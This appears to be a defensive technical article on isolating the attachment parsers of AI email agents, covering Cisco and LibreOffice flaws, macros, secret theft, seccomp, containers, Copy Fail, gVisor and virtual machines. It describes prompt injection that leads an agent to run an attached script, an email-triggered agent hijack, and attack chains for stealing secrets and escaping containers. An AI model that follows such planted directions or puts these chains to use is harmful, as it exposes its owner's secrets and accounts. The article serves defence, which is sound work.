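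A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a statement with a blank in it and supplying the value separately. The database then never treats the value as part of the statement. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. A programmer can rule out all the flaws in this group by writing the parser correctly, but nobody can yet do the same for prompt injection.

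The other flaw, CVE-2026-76519, became public on 14 October. It allowed path traversal through the gateway's handling of attachments. Cisco (2026) explained in its advisory that an attacker could use a crafted attachment to write files anywhere on the gateway's operating system and so run commands as root. The flaw was in Advanced Malware Protection, the part of the product that looks for malicious files, and affected only gateways with the File Reputation service turned on. Such a service compares files with a database of known good and bad ones.

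Cisco offered no workaround for either flaw. Turning off File Reputation would seem to remove the danger from the October flaw, since gateways with the feature off were not vulnerable, but the gateway would then lose a malware check.

Attackers used both flaws. In each advisory, Cisco wrote that it had contacted customers whose cloud-hosted gateways showed malicious activity. *Cisco warns customers of actively exploited zero-day in email gateways* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Cisco learned of the September attacks before it published a patch, and didn't say who was behind them or how many customers they hit. Cisco learned of attacks on the second flaw in October, according to ICTjournal's *Cisco corrige une faille critique déjà exploitée dans Secure Email Gateway* (2026). Intruder's *CVE-2026-76519* (2026) reports that CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on the day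 of the disclosure, with a deadline three days later.

Some customers may already have had the fix for October's path traversal flaw, which ICTjournal calls a zero-day. gHale (2026), in *Cisco Updates Secure Email Gateway, Web Manager*, reports that Cisco's engineers found multiple flaws in an internal review, including the two that attackers were exploiting. Cisco seems to have fixed both at the same time. In September it told customers to install version 15.5.5-014, 16.0.4-302 or 16.5.0-780, and in October it listed 15.5.5-014 and 16.5.0-780 again as the fixes for the path traversal flaw. Customers who installed either of these in September were probably protected from it a month before they heard about it.

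Customers who had chosen 16.0.4-302, however, could still be vulnerable even though they had followed the advice they were given, as with Tika. The October advisory told everyone on the 16.0 branch to move to another version. gHale (2026), in *Cisco Clears Secure Email Gateway Issue*, notes that Cisco also distributed the fix for every supported version in an update to Content Scanner Tools, the package that inspects attachments. This update was quicker than changing versions and didn't require a restart.

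It is also possible that attackers found the October flaw by comparing the September release with the one before it, which AI models can now do quickly. Cisco has given only the month in which it learned of the attacks, so the public evidence doesn't show whether they began before or after the fix.

Cisco had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2024-20401, in July 2024. It also let a crafted attachment overwrite files on the gateway's operating system, which could lead to full control, and it also depended on optional protection features, in this case file analysis and content filters.

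Victims may find it hard to tell what happened, because an attacker with root can delete the traces. Cisco therefore recommended comparing the gateway's logs with network and firewall logs kept on other machines. Some customers of the cloud-hosted version couldn't search the gateway's logs themselves and had to rely on Cisco to contact them. An agent's owner has the same problem if the only record of what a parser did is on the machine where it ran.

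### Scanning attachments before the agent opens them

Scanning every file before the agent opens it, as people often suggest, gives attackers another program to target. A scanner needs parsers for at least as many formats as the agent does, and it often runs with more privileges. An attacker could take over the Barracuda and Cisco security gateways by sending them a file. Barracuda's flaw was in the step that screened attachments, and Cisco's October flaw existed only on gateways with an extra check turned on.

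All of the company's mail passes through the gateway, and a researcher at VulnCheck told Kapko that the September flaw could also let an attacker stay there and quietly read messages. The researcher expected worse harm for companies that run the gateway on their own premises, because the attacker could move from it to other internal machines. A gateway in Cisco's cloud has the same software and the same flaw, but is less likely to have access to those machines.

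Scanners are still good at recognising known malicious files, which is what they were designed to do. Attackers who send the same malware to thousands of companies can't easily keep it out of the scanners' databases, and a scanner stops it before a person or agent has to make a decision. A scanner can also look for familiar tricks, such as double dots in the names inside an archive or external entities in a form. These checks are easy to run and catch attackers who copy someone else's method, probably including most of those who exploit a flaw after its disclosure.

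A scanner is much weaker against a new crafted file because it has no signature for a flaw that nobody has reported. The Barracuda attackers sent their archives through a screening device for months before Barracuda noticed. Even when a scanner correctly finds nothing wrong, the agent's parser may interpret the file differently. PDF libraries differ in what text they extract from a page, and archive readers can differ in which files they find in an archive, so an attacker can look for a file that is harmless when the scanner parses it but harmful when the agent does.

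A scanner can't look inside an encrypted archive without the password, and attackers have long put the password in the covering email so that the recipient can open the file. A helpful agent may read the email, find the password and unlock an archive that no scanner has inspected. The agent's owner can guard against this by rejecting encrypted attachments or by scanning the files after the agent unpacks them.

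How useful a scan is also depends on what happens to the file afterwards. If the agent opens it in a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing of value, a scan adds less, because known malware can do little harm there. But agents also forward attachments to colleagues and save them to shared drives, where a person may open them on an ordinary computer. A scan might protect that person, since the file is no longer confined to the virtual machine.

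Some scanning can safely take place outside the virtual machine. For example, a program can compute an attachment's fingerprint, a short number calculated from all the file's bytes, and look it up in a database of known malware. The program doesn't need to understand the file's format to do this, so the file has very little to attack. But changing a single byte gives a different fingerprint, so the lookup catches only exact copies.

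A more thorough scan has to unpack archives, decode images and read PDFs, and code that does this tends to have flaws. A crafted file, such as a zip bomb, can also stall the scanner. A full scanner should therefore run, like the agent's own parsers, in an isolated machine, without root on anything that matters and without access to the mailbox or its passwords. An owner who can't arrange this may be better off leaving the scanning to the mail provider, which does it on its own machines before the message arrives, than installing a scanner next to the agent's secrets.

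## Macros and other code carried inside documents

A document can also contain a program that the office suite is designed to run. Usually this is a macro, which automates work inside the application, such as formatting a monthly report or filling a column with exchange rates. Microsoft Office macros are written in VBA, a language that can read and write files, download data and start other programs.

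A macro's author can tie it to an event, such as the opening of the document, so that the application runs it without the user choosing to. Collabora's *Security Level*, a help page for an office suite built on LibreOffice, warns that a macro can start automatically and delete or rename files. A macro runs inside the application's process, so it can do anything the user who opened the document could do.

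An attacker who uses macros doesn't need a flaw in the application, such as a buffer overflow or a poorly checked file name, because the application is designed to run macros. Installing updates therefore doesn't help, and the only protection is a rule about which macros may run.

### Microsoft's 2022 block

For years, Office let users decide whether to run a document's macros. It showed a banner with a button to enable them, and attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* describes Word files that installed the Emotet malware this way. The security firm Expel found that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped JavaScript files began 82 percent of the incidents it classed as "pre-ransomware" in the first quarter of 2022, according to IT Brew (2022).

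In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet. It withdrew the change in July after some customers complained, then quickly reinstated it, as The Record reported. The block began reaching Office's main update channel on 27 July 2022 and reached the slowest business channel in January 2023. The banner Office now shows on these files has no button to enable macros, so a user who wants to run them has to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

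Office recognises files from the internet by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. The label includes a number for the zone the file came from (3 means the internet). Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists the checks in order. Macros run if the file is in a folder the owner has marked as trusted, or if a publisher the owner trusts has signed them. Office then applies any rules set by an administrator, followed by an exception for documents whose macros the user had already enabled. If none of these checks determines whether the macros run, Office blocks them in a marked file.

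The label records only where a file came from, and it is easy to lose. It exists only on disks that use NTFS, the standard Windows file system, so it disappears when someone copies the file to a memory stick with an older format. Files that arrive through OneDrive's sync program never get it. The block itself covers only Office for Windows, not the Mac, phone or web versions.

### What attackers did next

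Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022 in the email campaigns the firm tracks. According to Computer Weekly, campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 a month to about 21. Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as RAR archives and ISO disk images, rose by 175 percent. Information Security Buzz reports that the use of shortcuts alone rose by 1,675 percent, which suggests that few attackers had used them before. Containers appealed to attackers partly because Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but often didn't mark the files inside it. Wixey, writing for the security firm Sophos, saw the same shift, with more attacks in archives and disk images and fewer detections of common Office formats.

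Proofpoint's vice-president of threat research attributed the fall to the new obstacles to enabling macros. But the count ends in June 2022, a month before the block reached the main update channel, so most of the fall came before most users had the block. Attackers probably moved early because Microsoft had announced the change and had already turned off an older kind of Excel macro. The figures are good evidence that attackers adapt quickly, but weaker evidence of how well the block works.

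By 2025, many attackers had stopped relying on documents. Huntress' *ClickFix Won't Die. Neither Will Matanbuchus* ranks ClickFix among the most common ways into a network that year. A ClickFix page tricks people into copying a malicious command and pasting it into their own computer. In September 2026, IntelFusions' *A spy trojan swaps zero-days for a plain phishing email* described a similar change in the delivery of DarkMe, a spying program. Attackers had earlier spread it with zero-days, flaws they exploited before a fix existed. Now they emailed a link to a Windows program named image.pif, disguised as a picture. Someone on each of two networks double-clicked it.

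Much of this is harmless to an agent on Linux, where a Windows shortcut or a .pif file does nothing by itself. Ordinary macro malware would often fail there too. A poster on LibreOffice's mailing list (2021) thought Excel's VBA was unlikely to run in Calc, LibreOffice's spreadsheet program. But LibreOffice has its own macro languages, and an attacker who expects an agent to open the file can write macros in those instead.

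### LibreOffice without a window

An agent reading a Word or Excel file on Linux often uses LibreOffice in "headless" mode, without a window, to convert the file to PDF or text. Linux doesn't have the Mark of the Web, so blocking macros depends on LibreOffice's own settings.

LibreOffice has four macro security levels. At the lowest, every macro runs without confirmation. At Medium, the user must confirm macros from unknown sources. At Very High, macros run only from folders the user has marked as trusted.

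The default macro security level is High, which depends on digital signatures, but descriptions of it conflict. Collabora's help text first describes it as allowing signed macros from any source, then as allowing only those from a trusted source. Kaspersky describes it as running any signed macro by default, and recommends Very High. Since an attacker can sign a macro too, the agent's owner should choose Very High and make sure that the folder where the agent saves attachments isn't trusted.

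When LibreOffice converts a file from the command line, the file's macros shouldn't run, even if somebody has set the macro level to Low. LibreOffice's help page on command-line options doesn't say whether macros can run during conversion, but the source code suggests they can't. In *dispatchwatcher.cxx*, opening a file normally passes an instruction to apply the configured macro level, while converting one passes no macro instruction. A comment in *docmacromode.hxx*, from version 7.4, states that a document opened without such an instruction should never execute macros.

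Many agents instead control LibreOffice from a script, through its programming interface. Macros are also disabled by default there, and a developer confirmed on Apache's bug tracker in 2005 that this was deliberate. But the script can choose another mode, including one that runs every macro without a warning. A coding agent that writes its own conversion script could pick that mode by copying an old example, so the owner should check for it.

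### Macros that ignored the setting

These rules work only if the program checks them every time before it runs a macro, and LibreOffice sometimes failed to do so. LibreOffice's *Security Advisories* lists 24 flaws announced on 16 November 2026. In one of them, CVE-2026-84443, LibreOffice ran macros tied to events in a Base database file without applying the security setting, so opening or converting the file could run any command. CVE-2026-101930 was the same mistake for web pages, whose macros could run on opening at any security level. Anthropic found both flaws with AI agents, and versions 26.2.7 and 26.8.2 fix them.

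Scripts have got past LibreOffice's checks on document events before. In 2019 a developer described on the project's mailing list a series of scripts that had done so, and how people then repeatedly found ways around each new check.

A macro may do harm even without running. LibreOffice stores password-protected macros in a compiled form, which it may read as it loads the document. Two of the November flaws were memory errors in the code that reads this compiled form.

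Other flaws let a spreadsheet run code that isn't a macro. Calc can link a range of cells to an outside database, and the link can name the driver, a piece of Java code that handles the connection. Until a fix announced in October 2026, a spreadsheet could name a driver on a remote server, and LibreOffice would download and run it when the user opened the file. LibreOffice showed no macro warning, but the attack worked only if Java was enabled (The Hacker News, *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings*, 2026).

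LibreOffice's developers then required the driver's address to be a file address. In November they had to add that the file must be on the local machine, because the first rule still allowed files from elsewhere. They also closed a separate route through pivot tables, which five people or teams had reported, perhaps because they had learned where to look from the October fix. An agent that only converts documents rarely needs Java, so leaving it out of the installation removes this whole group of attacks with little loss of function.

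### Links and templates that load on opening

A document can do damage just by making the application fetch something. A Word file can name a template at a web address, which Word downloads when the document opens. The template may contain the macros, so a scanner that checks only the attachment finds none. Downloading and running are separate steps, and a defence may stop only one. When Huntress (2021) tested a protective measure against a crafted Word file, the file still seemed to download the attacker's package, but the code in it didn't run.

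An attack on an agent may need only the download, which tells the sender that something opened the file and can carry data out. LibreOffice had a flaw that let a link include the value of an environment variable, a setting the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Programmers commonly use these variables to give an agent its passwords and keys, so opening a document could send a key to the attacker's server. Codean Labs' *Exploiting LibreOffice (CVE-2024-12425 and CVE-2024-12426)* reports that this worked both on desktops and on servers that convert files without opening a window. LibreOffice's developers added a check, but other kinds of link got around it, so they extended it twice, in fixes announced in September and October 2026.

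Links can also pull local files into the document, much as the Tika flaw did. Before the October fixes, a spreadsheet could load a file from the agent's machine into its cells. Through one of the November flaws, a crafted video could make the media software on Linux read a local file and draw its text into the video's preview image, which LibreOffice then included in the exported PDF.

LibreOffice has an option that stops documents outside trusted folders from loading linked images and other content, but it is off by default. An agent's owner should turn it on and also block LibreOffice's network access, because until a recent fix the option failed to stop a web page from loading a linked background image.

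### Scripts in PDFs and archives

PDFs can contain JavaScript, which forms use to check entries and add up totals. The script runs only in a program with a JavaScript engine, such as Adobe's reader or a web browser. A library like pypdf extracts the text without executing the script. An agent that opens PDFs in a browser to take a screenshot may allow the script to run, and should turn scripting off if it can.

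An archive can hold a script that no parser would run, along with a message asking the agent to run it. The sender might claim that the figures are in a protected format and that setup.sh will unpack them. This resembles ClickFix, which works because people naturally follow directions, according to Huntress' *Someone's Hands Are on Your Keyboard Then Your Whole Network*. Language models also learn to follow directions, and a coding agent often has a shell where it can carry them out. Unlike a macro, this attack gives the model a chance to refuse, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Turning off macros doesn't prevent the attack, so the owner has to take away the agent's shell while it handles mail from strangers, or confine the agent to a machine where a hostile script can't reach anything valuable.

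### Ways to remove the code

An agent loses little by turning macros off. Some spreadsheets depend on them, such as a price list that calculates each discount with a function its author wrote in VBA. But LibreOffice may not run that function correctly, so allowing macros would add the danger without reliably producing the discount. The agent can ask the sender for a PDF instead. Turning macros off does not protect against links, or against flaws like the one in Base files.

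For most attachments, it is safer to extract the text without starting an office suite. A modern Word or Excel file is a ZIP archive that keeps its macros in a separate part, so a small library can read the text without opening that part. Such a library usually cannot run macros or load database drivers, though it is still a parser and can have flaws. It loses layout and charts, and it may not read the older .doc and .xls formats.

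The library also can't recalculate a spreadsheet's formulas. Excel saves the last result of each formula beside the formula, so the library can still report the discount from the price list. But that result may be out of date, and the sender can put a false one there. If a macro fills in the cells only when the file opens, the library reads them as empty.

The third method is to rebuild the file. A tool reads the document and writes a new one that contains only approved elements, such as text, tables and pictures, or only an image of each page. The copy loses the original's macros, form scripts and attached files, and no longer matches its digital signature. Formulas that call a macro stop working when someone recalculates the sheet. The tool has to parse the malicious original, so it needs as much isolation as LibreOffice does.

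Converting a file to another format doesn't reliably remove its macros. A user reported on LibreOffice's bug tracker that converting an old Word file to .docx without opening a window left the macros in the new file, although an earlier version of LibreOffice had removed them.

Rebuilding is most useful when the agent passes the document on to a person. If an agent on Linux saves an attachment to a shared OneDrive folder, the sync program delivers it to a colleague's Windows computer without the Mark of the Web, so Office's block on macros from the internet doesn't apply. The same file sent directly by email would have had the mark.

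## What a hijacked parser can reach on a shared host

On a shared host, a parser runs beside secrets, other services or other people's work. An attacker who hijacks the parser can usually collect a great deal without exploiting a second flaw.

Secrets in environment variables are the easiest to steal. A parser that runs as a library shares the agent's memory, and one that runs as a separate program inherits a copy of the variables unless the agent removes them first. Linux also exposes each process's starting environment as a file. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, another process can read this file if it passes one of the kernel's checks for debuggers, which a process with the same user ID normally does. The file doesn't change when the program later modifies its variables, so deleting a variable after reading a key from it may still leave the key exposed.

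The parser can also open any file that its account can read. On an agent's machine, these files may include an SSH key that logs in to other servers, credentials saved in the home folder by a cloud provider's command-line tool, and the agent's own settings. The parser can stop other programs that run under the same account and, on some systems, read passwords from their memory. Ubuntu blocks most of this memory reading by default, but it doesn't stop the parser from reading the environment file.

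A hijacked parser can also get data and credentials from network services. A database on the same machine may accept any local connection without a password, because its owner assumed that only trusted programs would connect. Most cloud providers also run a metadata service at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254, which gives a machine information about itself. If the owner has assigned the machine a role in their cloud account, the service provides temporary credentials for that role. Programs don't need a password to get them, because running on the machine counts as proof of identity. An owner who has removed every key from the disk can easily forget these services.

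### One PDF, a mailbox token and a cloud key

Suppose a company's agent runs on a cloud server and handles the accounts department's mail. Its environment holds two secrets: a token for reading and sending the department's mail, and a key for the cloud storage where the company archives its invoices. An attacker emails a PDF that exploits the agent's PDF library, and the attacker's code runs inside the agent's process.

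The code copies both secrets and sends them over the internet to the attacker. If the exploit is well made, the parser then returns plausible text, and the agent files the invoice as usual. The attacker no longer needs the agent, because both secrets work from any computer until they expire or someone revokes them. Updating the PDF library or deleting the agent's server doesn't cancel them.

With the cloud key, the attacker can download every archived invoice, including customers' names and bank details. If the owner gave the key broader rights than the agent needed, as often happens, the attacker may also be able to delete backups or start new machines at the company's expense.

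The mailbox token is probably worth more. The attacker can read years of correspondence and, from the company's real address, ask customers to pay into a new account. The token also gives access to other accounts, because most websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. The attacker can search the mailbox for services the department uses, such as a supplier's ordering site, request a reset at each one and read the links as they arrive. A read-only token is enough for this, although the attacker can't use it to delete the messages afterwards. Sites that also require a hardware key or a code from an app will stop the attack, but sites that send the code by email won't.

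The token therefore gives access to every account registered to that address, and few companies have a list of those accounts. An owner can reduce the danger by giving the agent a new address with no accounts registered to it and forwarding only the invoices there.

Some agents hold far more than a mailbox token. The prompt injection flaw in AgenticMail let any outside email resume the owner's agent session. NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail* lists what the resumed agent could do under the operator's login: run shell commands, write and edit files, and fetch web pages. Another part of the same software checked that a message came from the operator before acting on it, but the developers had left this check out of the more powerful part, which GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026) classes as missing authentication. An attacker who hijacked a parser inside such an agent could use the same login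 without having to persuade a model.

### A separate process and a separate account

An owner can separate the parser from the secrets in several ways without using a virtual machine. The weakest is to run the parser as a separate process. An overflow in an image decoder then can't overwrite the agent's data, and if the decoder crashes, the agent keeps running. The agent can also start the parser with an empty environment. This protects well against accidents but offers little protection against an attacker if both processes have the same user ID, because the parser can still open the key files and read the agent's environment through `/proc/<pid>/environ` on Linux.

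Giving the parser its own user account is much better. The account needs access only to the parser's program files and one working folder. The kernel then blocks the parser from reading the agent's environment or any key file the agent keeps private. In the Unstructured case, an account like this would have limited the attacker to overwriting files in the working folder. Setting one up takes almost no effort, and every Linux system supports it.

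A hijacked parser running under a separate account can still read files that are open to every account. Many programs create such files, and one of them may be a settings file containing a password. A separate account also doesn't restrict network access by itself, so the parser can still send data out, connect to local services and request credentials from the metadata service.

The parser can also still make system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, send data or do anything else outside the program's own memory. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the kernel code that handles each one may contain a flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw can become root, and the separation between accounts then no longer restricts them.

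### Filters on system calls and files

Linux can narrow this further with filters such as seccomp, which restricts which system calls a process may make, and Landlock, which restricts which folders it may read or write and which network ports it may use. A process can apply both to itself without being root and can't remove them afterwards, so the agent can start a parser with everything it doesn't need already blocked.

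*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines these filters for AI agents and can split a job into stages with different permissions. For an invoice, one stage could read the PDF without network access and pass the text to another stage, which has network access but never opens the file. A hijacked parser in the first stage would have no keys to read and no way to contact the metadata service. It could still choose what text to pass on, as Wang and Zheng point out, so the tool doesn't prevent prompt injection.

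The main argument for Sandlock is that it adds little overhead. On an ordinary workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a trivial program, for a total of about 6 milliseconds. Docker, the most widely used software for running containers, took roughly 44 times as long. Redis, a database, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, but ran at about 76 percent of full speed under Docker.

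For an agent that opens attachments, these savings matter less than they seem to. Wang and Zheng say it takes about 100 milliseconds to start a small virtual machine with a program called Firecracker. For an agent that opens a thousand attachments a day, Sandlock would save about a minute and a half daily. A coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute while a person waits has much more to gain. The more useful advantage for a mail agent is that Sandlock needs no root access, disk images or virtualization hardware, although it requires Linux 6.12 or later.

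There is less evidence that Sandlock is secure than that it is fast. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden address, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. These checks show that the filters work as configured, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox. The design also assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Wang and Zheng write that "a microVM [a small virtual machine] remains the right answer" for hostile code from many different customers. A mail agent is close to that case. The people who send it files aren't customers running programs, but a sender who hijacks the parser can run their own code on the machine.

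gVisor, a project that makes a competing kind of sandbox, describes a program behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise". This is a fair objection, because the kernel that enforces the filter also carries out every call that the filter allows. A filter is therefore as good as it is narrow. A small program that extracts text from PDFs needs few system calls, so an owner can block nearly all the rest. LibreOffice needs many more, and a filter loose enough for an entire office suite leaves a lot of the kernel exposed.

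### Containers

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux gives the group its own file tree, its own list of processes and its own network settings, and can limit how much memory and processor time it uses. Docker also applies a system-call filter by default. A parser in its own container can't see the agent's files or processes, and the owner doesn't have to write rules for each parser.

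How much a container helps depends on what the owner puts inside it. People often run the agent and all its parsers in a single container, which gives the host some protection but leaves the mailbox token within the parsers' reach. Some owners share their home folder with the container for convenience, including the keys stored there. Others give it access to Docker's control socket, which amounts to root on the host because a program can use it to start new containers with access to the whole disk. Programs inside a container can also often reach the metadata service unless the owner blocks it.

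Even a well-configured container uses the host's kernel. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, explains that this kernel provides the separate file trees, resource limits and filters, so an attacker who can exploit it from inside can get past all of them. Docker's default filter has to suit almost every containerized program, so it is much looser than a filter written for one parser. Flaws in code outside the kernel can also let an attacker out. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes CVE-2026-32193, a flaw that could allow a malicious document to lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to run code that escaped its container and opened a path to the user's data.

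### Copy Fail and the shared kernel

In April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed a kernel flaw that let attackers cross container boundaries on almost every Linux system. The original account is *Copy Fail* (2026), published under the name of the company's code-scanning tool, Xint Code.

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in an area called the page cache. Processes that open the same file all get the same copy, even if they run in different containers. Containers often share files because their owners built them from the same base image.

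Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was an error in the kernel's encryption code. It let any user change the cached copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time, even without permission to write to the file. Some Linux programs, such as the one for switching between accounts, run with root's rights no matter who starts them. An ordinary user could become root by altering the cached copy of one of these programs. An attacker in a container could also alter a file in use by the host or another container, which would then run the altered version.

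Many kernel exploits rely on precise timing and sometimes crash the machine, but this attack worked the first time, and the same short script worked on all four Linux distributions the researchers tested. The attack never changed the file on the disk, so someone who examined the disk afterwards would find the original. The altered copy would disappear when the machine restarted.

The flaw came from a series of changes made over six years. In 2011 developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's output buffer as scratch space. This was harmless at the time because only the kernel called the routine. In 2015 they gave ordinary programs access to this part of the kernel and converted the routine to a new interface, after which it wrote four bytes past the end of its output. Those bytes still landed in the calling program's own memory. In 2017 developers made the process faster by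 reusing memory, and the bytes could now land in a cached file. No one noticed the flaw for nearly nine years.

The discovery began when researcher Taeyang Lee suspected that cached files could reach the encryption code in a dangerous way. He gave the company's AI tool that hint and had it scan this part of the kernel, which took about an hour. Xint Code lists agent sandboxes among the systems that most urgently needed the fix. It also notes that an attacker can't use the flaw over the internet without first getting code to run on the machine. An attacker can do that with a crafted attachment that hijacks a parser.

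Extracting text from a PDF doesn't require the kernel's encryption interface, and few programs use it. Like the old image formats on phones, it was available to attackers because nobody had removed it. After the disclosure, the interface's maintainer accepted a change marking it as deprecated, according to a post on the oss-sec mailing list.

### How hard it was to block

A filter could in principle have stopped Copy Fail, because the attack had to open a particular type of socket, or communication channel, to reach the encryption code. Docker's default filter allowed this type. Docker's engineers tried to block it while many users were still waiting for a corrected kernel (Docker, 2026).

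Their first fix made the filter reject that type of socket. But Linux also has an older system call for creating sockets, which stores the type where the filter can't read it. The engineers couldn't block only the dangerous type, so they blocked the whole call. This cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including some game servers. Their second fix relied on AppArmor and SELinux, security features that check the type when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On machines with neither feature turned on, the older call could still create the dangerous type of socket. Docker told users that only a kernel update would remove the flaw.

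That update was slow to reach many of them. The researchers reported the flaw on 23 March, developers added a fix to the main kernel on 1 April, and the details became public on 29 April. Xint Code wrote that most major distributions were already shipping the fix, but Docker reported that most had none ready when the exploit appeared and that Ubuntu still lacked one on 27 May. On 1 May, CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to Borecraft (2026).

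Customers who rent containers have to wait for their provider to update the kernel. On 30 May, Rieder (2026), a Microsoft employee, posted *Container Apps nodes running outdated kernel (6.6.130.1-3)* on Microsoft's support forum, reporting that machines in Microsoft's Azure Container Apps service were still running a vulnerable kernel. Microsoft's own version of Linux had included the fix for more than three weeks. Rieder asked whether there was any way to force an update.

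Copy Fail was one of several such flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its container service include five notices, published between 30 April and 14 May 2026, about kernel flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges on the machine running the containers. Google advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". Google has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a stronger alternative, but its own list of flaws supports the advice.

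On 22 September a security firm published an exploit for CVE-2026-80521 that lets an attacker in an ordinary container gain root on the host. The main kernel had contained the fix since 6 August, but Whittaker found that Ubuntu's current long-term release was still vulnerable. In October someone sent reports of six unfixed Linux flaws to public mailing lists, one of them with a working exploit. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this exploit, like Copy Fail, changes the cached contents of files that the attacker can only read. The exploit uses a route that developers missed when they fixed a similar flaw in the spring.

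A tight filter would help against some of these flaws. One written for a PDF text extractor would have blocked the socket type that Copy Fail needed, since the extractor never uses it. The September flaw is harder to filter out because it involves Unix sockets, which many programs use to communicate on the same machine. A simple text extractor can do without them, but an office suite probably can't. An owner also has to write the filter before knowing where the next flaw will be.

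### gVisor, a kernel in user space

gVisor deals with this problem by placing a second kernel between the parser and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. When the parser makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries it out with its own code, and it never passes the call straight through. If the parser asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel plays no part.

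To let gVisor handle many of a program's requests without the host's kernel, its developers had to rewrite a large part of Linux from scratch, including its file handling and networking. They used Go, a memory-safe language, and left out many specialised features. gVisor still needs the host for some requests, such as reading a real file. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the small set of host calls it can make for these. The main program can't create network sockets on the host unless the owner turns on host networking. If the owner turns off an option called directfs, the main program can't open files on the host either, and a separate helper process opens them for it. To escape, an attacker would generally have to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can reach.

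Containers running under gVisor were safe from the flaws described in all five of Google's spring 2026 notices, including Copy Fail. gVisor blocked several unrelated flaws without anyone having to predict them, which Docker's filter did not do.

gVisor still shares some things with the host. Both run on the same processor, so a program inside may be able to work out secrets from subtle effects on the hardware, such as timing. It relies on the host's kernel to limit memory and processor use. It also can't protect against errors in the software that starts containers. In June 2026 Google announced several flaws in containerd, which does this job in its service, and Google Cloud notes that containerd processes some of the dangerous settings on the host before gVisor starts. An attacker needs permission to create containers to use these flaws, and a parser should never have that.

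A sandbox doesn't protect secrets stored inside it or reachable over its network. Chatelard, writing for the hosting company Koyeb, found that programs under gVisor in Google's container service could reach the metadata service when a certain network policy was applied, because the policy turned off the usual block. An owner should therefore test from inside the sandbox that the metadata service's address doesn't respond. It is simplest to give the parser no network access, since it only has to read one file and return text.

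gVisor is slower than a plain container for programs that make many system calls, and some programs won't run in it because they need a feature its developers left out. Wang and Zheng put its starting time at about 200 milliseconds. Few people would notice this delay when an agent processes an invoice, so for an owner who already uses containers, switching the parser to gVisor is a large improvement for little effort. A virtual machine instead gives the parser a complete Linux kernel of its own, which would have confined Copy Fail to that machine, as Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, explains on behalf of a company that sells such sandboxes, although The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) shows that this boundary can fail too.

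## How a disposable virtual machine isolates the parser

A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. If an attacker hijacks the parser and becomes root in the guest, they control a kernel that no other machine uses. To reach the mailbox token on the host, they still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs guests and keeps them apart with help from the processor.

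### Guest mode and the second set of page tables

On Linux, part of the hypervisor is a kernel component called KVM. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, by Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues, explains that KVM relies on virtualization features built into Intel and AMD processors and adds a "guest mode" to the kernel's existing modes. In guest mode, the processor runs the guest's instructions directly, so most of them take no longer than usual. The guest kernel can do normal kernel work, such as switching between processes, but this affects only the guest. When the guest tries to do something that involves the rest of the machine, such as using a device, the processor leaves guest mode and returns control to the host.

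Memory needs separate protection, because a kernel normally decides which memory each program can use. It does this through page tables, which the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into locations in the memory chips, in blocks of 4,096 bytes called pages. The kernel can edit these tables, but ordinary programs can't. On an ordinary machine, an attacker who controls the kernel can therefore reach every page.

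In guest mode, the processor translates a memory address in two steps. It uses the guest kernel's tables to find a page number within the guest, then the hypervisor's tables to find the corresponding page of real memory. Suppose the host gives a guest 512 megabytes, or 131,072 pages, numbered from 0. If the parser reads an address that the guest's tables map to page 1,200, the hypervisor's tables might map that page to real page 830,415. In another guest, page 1,200 would map to a different real page.

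Suppose the attacker has taken over the guest kernel and somehow knows that the mailbox token is in real page 830,416. They can write that number into the guest's tables, but the processor will look up page 830,416 in the hypervisor's tables, where this guest's entries stop at 131,071. The lookup fails, and the processor hands control to the hypervisor. No number the attacker could write leads to the token, and they can't add an entry to the hypervisor's tables because those tables are outside the guest's memory.

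### Emulated devices

A guest also needs a way to receive files, so the hypervisor emulates devices such as a disk. To read from the disk, the guest kernel writes a request in its own memory, listing which blocks to read and where to put them, and then signals the device. The signal makes the processor leave guest mode. A program on the host then reads the request, copies the blocks from an ordinary file that serves as the guest's disk, and lets the guest continue.

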